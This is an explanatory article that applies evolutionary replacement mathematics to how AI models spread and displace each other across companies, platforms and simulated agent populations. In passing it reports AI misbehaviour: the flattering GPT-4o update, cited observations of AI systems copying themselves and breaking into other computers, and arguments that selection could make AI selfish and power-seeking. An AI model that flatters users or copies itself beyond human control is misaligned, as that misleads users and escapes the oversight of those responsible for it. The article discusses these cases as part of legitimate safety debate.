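Depending on how strict it is, a gatekeeper can keep a harmful variant out of every slot it controls or let it into all of them. Suppose each gatekeeper rejects the variant 90% of the time. The table compares one gatekeeper that controls every slot with ten that each control a tenth of the slots and decide independently.

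| Outcome | One gatekeeper | Ten gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| The variant reaches no slots | 90% | 35% |
| The variant reaches every slot | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average share of slots it reaches | 10% | 10% |

Concentration doesn't change a variant's average reach, but a single gatekeeper makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. With ten gatekeepers, the variant usually gets in somewhere but in practice never everywhere.

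The table also assumes that users stay on the same platform. If people who want the variant can move to whichever site allows it, the most permissive gatekeeper matters more than the average one, as the move from Civitai to Hugging Face suggests. This is a much bigger problem for open models, because their files still work after a platform bans them. A company that keeps a closed model on its own machines doesn't have this problem, although a rival could still release something similar.

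A single strict gatekeeper also has drawbacks. Models without safeguards have legitimate uses. The head of an AI security company told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research, and a counterterrorism researcher said that police may use them to simulate possible attacks. The developer of the automated tool objects more broadly to letting a handful of companies decide what a model may discuss, according to Michigan Public. A gatekeeper that rejects 90% of harmful models may also reject many harmless ones, which never reach users if there is no other route.

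Which arrangement is safer depends partly on the harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a problem largely because it reached so many people at once, and a single company could withdraw it within days. A few skilled users can do serious damage with a model that helps write malware, and they are also the people most likely to find a copy after a ban.

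## Where do these models break down for AI?

Timing is the most serious problem. A variant may need years to fill every slot, but AI companies release new models every few weeks, so most contests never finish. Several other assumptions also fail, though other mathematical models can correct for most of these problems.

| Assumption | What happens with AI models | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The number of slots is fixed | Developers keep adding slots | Follow each variant's growth |
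| Each step changes one slot | One provider can change thousands | Group slots by who decides |
| A slot runs one model | Many applications run several | Give each task a slot, or count requests |
| Fitness is constant | It depends on what others use | Let fitness vary with the number of users |
| Edges stay the same | Platforms change their rules | Let edges change too |
| One contest ends before the next begins | New variants arrive midway | Follow shares over time |
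| New variants differ at random | Developers design and test them | Model the design stage separately |

### More slots every month

As Banyongrakkul and colleagues found, software projects add models far more often than they replace them.

Such growth helps new variants survive. Suppose half of all copies go into new slots and half replace an existing model. In a very large population, a variant with r = 1.1 that starts in one slot has a 55% chance of surviving for as long as the growth continues (1 − 0.5/1.1), compared with 9% in a population of fixed size. A variant with r = 0.9 has a 44% chance, compared with practically none, even though its share of the growing population shrinks.

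As the number of slots grows, a model can also gain slots while losing share. If an established model holds all 1,000 slots and a newcomer takes 900 of the next 1,000, the established model gains 100 slots but its share falls to 55%, even though neither model has replaced the other in any slot.

A better model for this case tracks each variant's growth rate. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) does this for lineages in a population that can grow or shrink.

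### One decision, many slots

When a provider changes a default, thousands of slots can switch together. This makes selection much weaker, because luck matters more when there are fewer separate decisions.

Suppose ten companies each run 100 slots and always change all 100 at once. A new variant starts in one company's 100 slots. The companies act as ten slots, so the Moran formula with N = 10 applies. The second column shows what would happen if the same 1,000 slots changed one at a time.

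| New variant | Ten companies decide | 1,000 slots change separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% advantage | 15% | 99.99% |
| 10% disadvantage | 6% | Practically 0% |

Grouping slots by decision-maker is therefore essential. It is also easy, because the replacement events described earlier already allow any number of sites to change in one step. Some simulations relax the Moran process in a similar way. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, which isn't about AI models, simulated learners die when their fitness falls to zero, so none, one or several can die in a single step.

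### Several models in one application

Fradkin found that coding tools such as Cline and Roo Code used several models heavily at the same time. If a tool that sends 70% of its requests to Claude and 30% to Gemini switches to an even split, Gemini gains a lot of work, but no replacement occurs in the Moran process.

If a coding tool uses one model to plan changes and another to write the code, each task can be its own slot. If it spreads similar requests across both models, each model's share of requests is a better measure than a count of slots, and OpenRouter already publishes such shares.

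### When fitness depends on other users

Popularity can make a model more useful, because other companies build tools for it and new employees already know how to use it. Dalla Riva points out that models also change the world they have to predict, since their text enters later training data and their code becomes infrastructure.

The Moran formula can allow for this. Let r₁ be the newcomer's fitness when it holds one slot, r₂ its fitness when it holds two, and so on. Its fixation probability from one slot is then

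**1 / [1 + 1/r₁ + 1/(r₁r₂) + … + 1/(r₁r₂…r_(N−1))].**

Suppose a newcomer among 100 slots has a fitness of 0.9 while it holds fewer than half of them and 1.1 once it holds at least half. If it starts with one slot, its chance of taking over all 100 is about 0.03%, compared with 9% if its fitness were always 1.1. If it starts with 50, its chance is 50%. A company that can launch a model everywhere at once may therefore succeed with one that would have failed if it had spread from customer to customer.

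### 512 simulated users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a population of 512 users in which each user's success depends on what the others choose. Each user had an AI assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models had written strategies for both instructions in advance, as computer code.

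The assistants played three games in groups of four or 64:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all the players.
- In the collective risk game, everybody gains if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, and greedy harvesting can destroy it.

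Someone who contributes one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, so the advantage of being selfish is much larger in the bigger group.

After each round of games, every user compared results with another randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% when their results were equal and 73% when the other user was ahead by the largest possible margin. Each user's model and instruction also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues repeated this for 2,000 generations and ran each version 100 times.

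The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group can get and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users who chose the group's good | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

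Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of cooperative assistants, which hardly ever happens in large groups. Willis and colleagues think these small groups did so well in two of the games that other users copied them.

The population settled into a typical mix of models and instructions and fluctuated around it, with no combination taking over permanently. In the collective risk game with large groups, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini instructed to be selfish averaged 80% of users. In an analysis based on fixation probability, this mix would count as a temporary stage, although it was the long-run result.

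Under the study's settings, no trait could become permanently fixed. With 512 users and two traits each, random changes introduced about 2.6 new traits per generation, so even a complete takeover couldn't last. The steady supply of newcomers is the useful comparison with AI, since real markets have one too.

The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and it let users copy anyone, so no graph limited whom they could copy. The results were also sensitive to how strongly users responded to payoffs, though larger groups still carried a greater risk of poor outcomes.

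### Platforms that redraw the edges

OpenRouter used at least three rules for its Auto Router in 2026, and each change altered which models could enter which slots and how easily. A map of the network made in June could therefore be wrong by August.

If a platform changes its rules for reasons unrelated to the competition among variants, a model can use a different set of edge weights for each period. Outcomes are harder to predict when the platform changes its rules in response to that competition.

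Suppose a platform makes its own model and leaves a rival alone until the rival holds 20 of 100 slots. The platform then moves the rival down its menus, which cuts the rival's fitness from 1.1 to 0.9. By the formula above, the rival's chance of taking over falls from 9% to about 1 in 7,500, but it still reaches 20 slots about 11% of the time. Anyone who measured the edges while the rival was small would find no bias against it.

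The fix for these models is to treat the platform as a player with its own aims and specify what it will do at each stage. This requires knowing the platform's plans, which modelers can't infer from usage data alone.

### New models arrive before old contests end

A variant with r = 1.1 that takes over a well-mixed population of 100 slots needs about 5,500 steps on average. Each step puts a copy in one slot, so each slot receives about 55 copies, many of them of the variant it already runs. For a variant with r = 2, each slot receives about 13 copies. How long the takeover takes depends on how often slots receive copies.

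| Each slot receives a copy | Average takeover time, r = 1.1 | Average takeover time, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 13 months | 3 months |
| Every month | 4.6 years | 13 months |
| Every 18 months | 83 years | 20 years |

The last row matches a customer who keeps each model until Microsoft retires it.

OpenAI's releases have come much faster. The retirement table above lists seven release dates from o1 on 5 December 2024 to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, an average of 41 days apart. The table leaves out models that weren't due to retire in those two groups, and all other companies' releases.

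Most newcomers that start in one slot disappear early and barely affect the contest, so serious challengers arrive less often than new releases. If every release had r = 1.1 and one in 11 would take over, a successful one would arrive about every 15 months. A takeover would take slightly less time than that with weekly copying, but with monthly copying, three or four more successful challengers would arrive before the first had finished taking over.

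A default can change in a day, so these times don't apply to it. But they show that one model's spread from customer to customer would usually overlap with another's. Biologists call the resulting competition between advantageous variants clonal interference.

Tracking each variant's share over time describes such a market better. A simple version multiplies each share by the variant's fitness in every round, then divides by the total so that the shares add up to 100%. Suppose variant A starts with a 90% share and a fitness of 1, B with 9% and 1.1, and C with 1% and 1.3.

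| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 20 | 26% | 18% | 56% |
| 30 | 3% | 5% | 91% |

B gains on A in every round but never leads the market, because C overtakes it. Its fixation probability would be close to zero, even though it served a fifth of users for a time.

### Variation with a purpose

Random mutation is also a poor description of how new models arise. Mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible, but AI systems that design their successors will change them deliberately, so *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* replaces random mutation with directed design.

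Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. Each individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation, there is a probability p that the first action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and otherwise the second does. Only individuals who chose the successful action have offspring.

If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses through a poor choice of f is

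**p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].**

With p = 0.8, this loss is about 0.19 per generation at f = 0.5 and 0.03 at f = 0.7. The three mechanisms reduce it differently:

- In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit a fixed f, and lineages with a better one grow faster.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn a better f and pass it on.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. They decide how many to create.

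Fine-tuning is partly Lamarckian, because a model's descendants keep some of what it learned. Agents can also direct Lamarckian inheritance themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep successful changes for later generations.

When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. It can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at first. Creating more variants always speeds up agent-directed evolution, but with diminishing returns. In the best case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

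But speed helps only if the test is right. If the true p is 0.8 and the test rewards agents for matching 0.6, they will settle at 0.6 and keep losing about 0.09 in growth per generation. More variants would only get them to 0.6 sooner. Natural selection acts on actual outcomes, so it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

Human developers face the same problem, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. The fitness of newcomers in a replacement graph therefore depends heavily on testing done before they enter a slot. A model of the graph needs a separate model of that testing stage to supply the newcomers.

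### Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces already puts AI systems under selection, which will make them selfish and hungry for power. The philosopher Maarten Boudry summarises the argument in a forum post called *The Selfish Machine*.

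Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in an academic paper, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Dog breeders select for obedience, and a company can do the same with its models. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They are more worried, though, and want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

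Boudry replied that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the second scenario is. Their answer, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), argues that breeding can itself go wrong, because developers increasingly judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also notes that researchers have already seen AI systems copy themselves without explicit instructions, and even break into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

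In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what happens inside their systems, but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He argues that a language model can't deceive the way an animal does, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. However, he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

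Most of the evidence about replacement fits the breeder scenario. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI choose their own default models, and developers choose most of the rest. Boudry's claim about deception is less convincing, because how users respond to a model can affect which versions a company keeps. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked, which could reinforce flattering falsehoods as easily as true answers. OpenAI was still acting as a breeder, though a careless one, because it chose the reward.

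Selection can also do damage without making anything selfish. In the simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, it reduced accuracy. They count Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026) among the warnings about uncontrolled evolution.

The mathematics of replacement applies in both scenarios because it requires only copying and displacement, but the two would require different graphs. In the breeder scenario, a provider's records could in principle show every edge, but an AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers would create edges that no one had recorded.

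Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between the two scenarios will be hard to use in regulation until somebody defines measurable thresholds. For AI agents, one possible measure of a shift from one scenario to the other is the share of new copies that no person or company approved.

### Companies as subpopulations

Another way to repair the graph is to put a whole population at each node. A node could be a company with ten slots, where models compete in the usual way. Occasionally a model migrates, meaning one company tries a model that another company uses. Migration happens separately from births and deaths, so the links between companies don't need a birth-death or death-birth rule.

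If migration is rare, one variant will normally have taken over a company before the next model arrives from outside. A newcomer then has to win twice, first inside its own company and then across the others. For a company with K slots, the Moran formula gives the chance that a single migrant takes over. Dividing the newcomer's chance by the established variant's chance in the reverse situation gives

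**r^(K−1).**

With ten slots per company, a 10% advantage for one slot becomes a ratio of about 2.4 between companies.

Suppose ten companies form a star, with one at the centre. The table gives the chance that a newcomer in a random slot takes over all 100 slots. The first column compares how often models migrate from each outer company to the centre with how often they migrate the other way.

| Inward migration ÷ outward migration | r = 1.1 | r = 0.9 |
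|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.00000004 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

In a well-mixed population of 100 slots, the two probabilities are 0.091 and 0.000003. The star therefore amplifies selection when models flow mainly towards the centre and suppresses it when they flow mainly outwards. Masuda's star of single slots behaved the same way, but here the central company has several slots whose models compete with each other.

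This version suits companies that share models freely among their own teams and only sometimes copy outsiders. It also requires knowing how often a company tries a model that another company already uses, which somebody could plausibly measure. But it still assumes that each company has a fixed number of slots and that each contest finishes before the next migrant arrives.

### What would make a customer switch?

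In economic models of adoption, a customer compares the benefits of each AI model with its price and the cost of switching, and can also choose to use none. The number of users can therefore grow or shrink.

Suppose a new model would save a clinic £500 a month, but testing it and rewriting the software would cost £6,000. Switching pays off after 12 months. If the clinic expects to use the model for 19 months, the median lifetime of the OpenAI models in the earlier table, it gains £3,500. If the model will last only eight months, like many specialised variants, switching would lose the clinic £2,000, so it should keep its current model.

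In a replacement graph, the clinic would appear to have a weak incoming edge. The economic model explains why the edge is weak and predicts that longer support would strengthen it. It can also distinguish a clinic that dislikes the new model from one that can't afford to switch. But it needs estimates of benefits and switching costs, which customers rarely publish.

### When is the graph still useful?

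Some results depend on very few of the models' assumptions. In a one-way broadcast, a variant that starts outside the source can never take over. This stays true even if the number of slots grows, thousands of slots change at once, or fitness varies. It fails only if somebody adds an edge back to the source.

Exact fixation probabilities demand much more:

- The list of slots stays nearly the same during the contest.
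- Each slot has its own decision-maker, or the researcher has grouped the slots that change together.
- Records show where each new model came from as well as which model it replaced.
- The platform keeps its rules the same.
- Contests usually finish before another serious challenger appears.

Few public markets for AI models come close to this. A better candidate is a population of AI agents inside one company, where software automatically copies the settings of successful agents to others. If there are 100 agents and each receives a copy every hour, settings with a 10% advantage that spread to every agent will take a little more than two days to do so, on average. That is far shorter than the gap between releases of the underlying model. The company could also log every replacement and choose the graph, so it could test directly whether a star graph strengthens or weakens selection.
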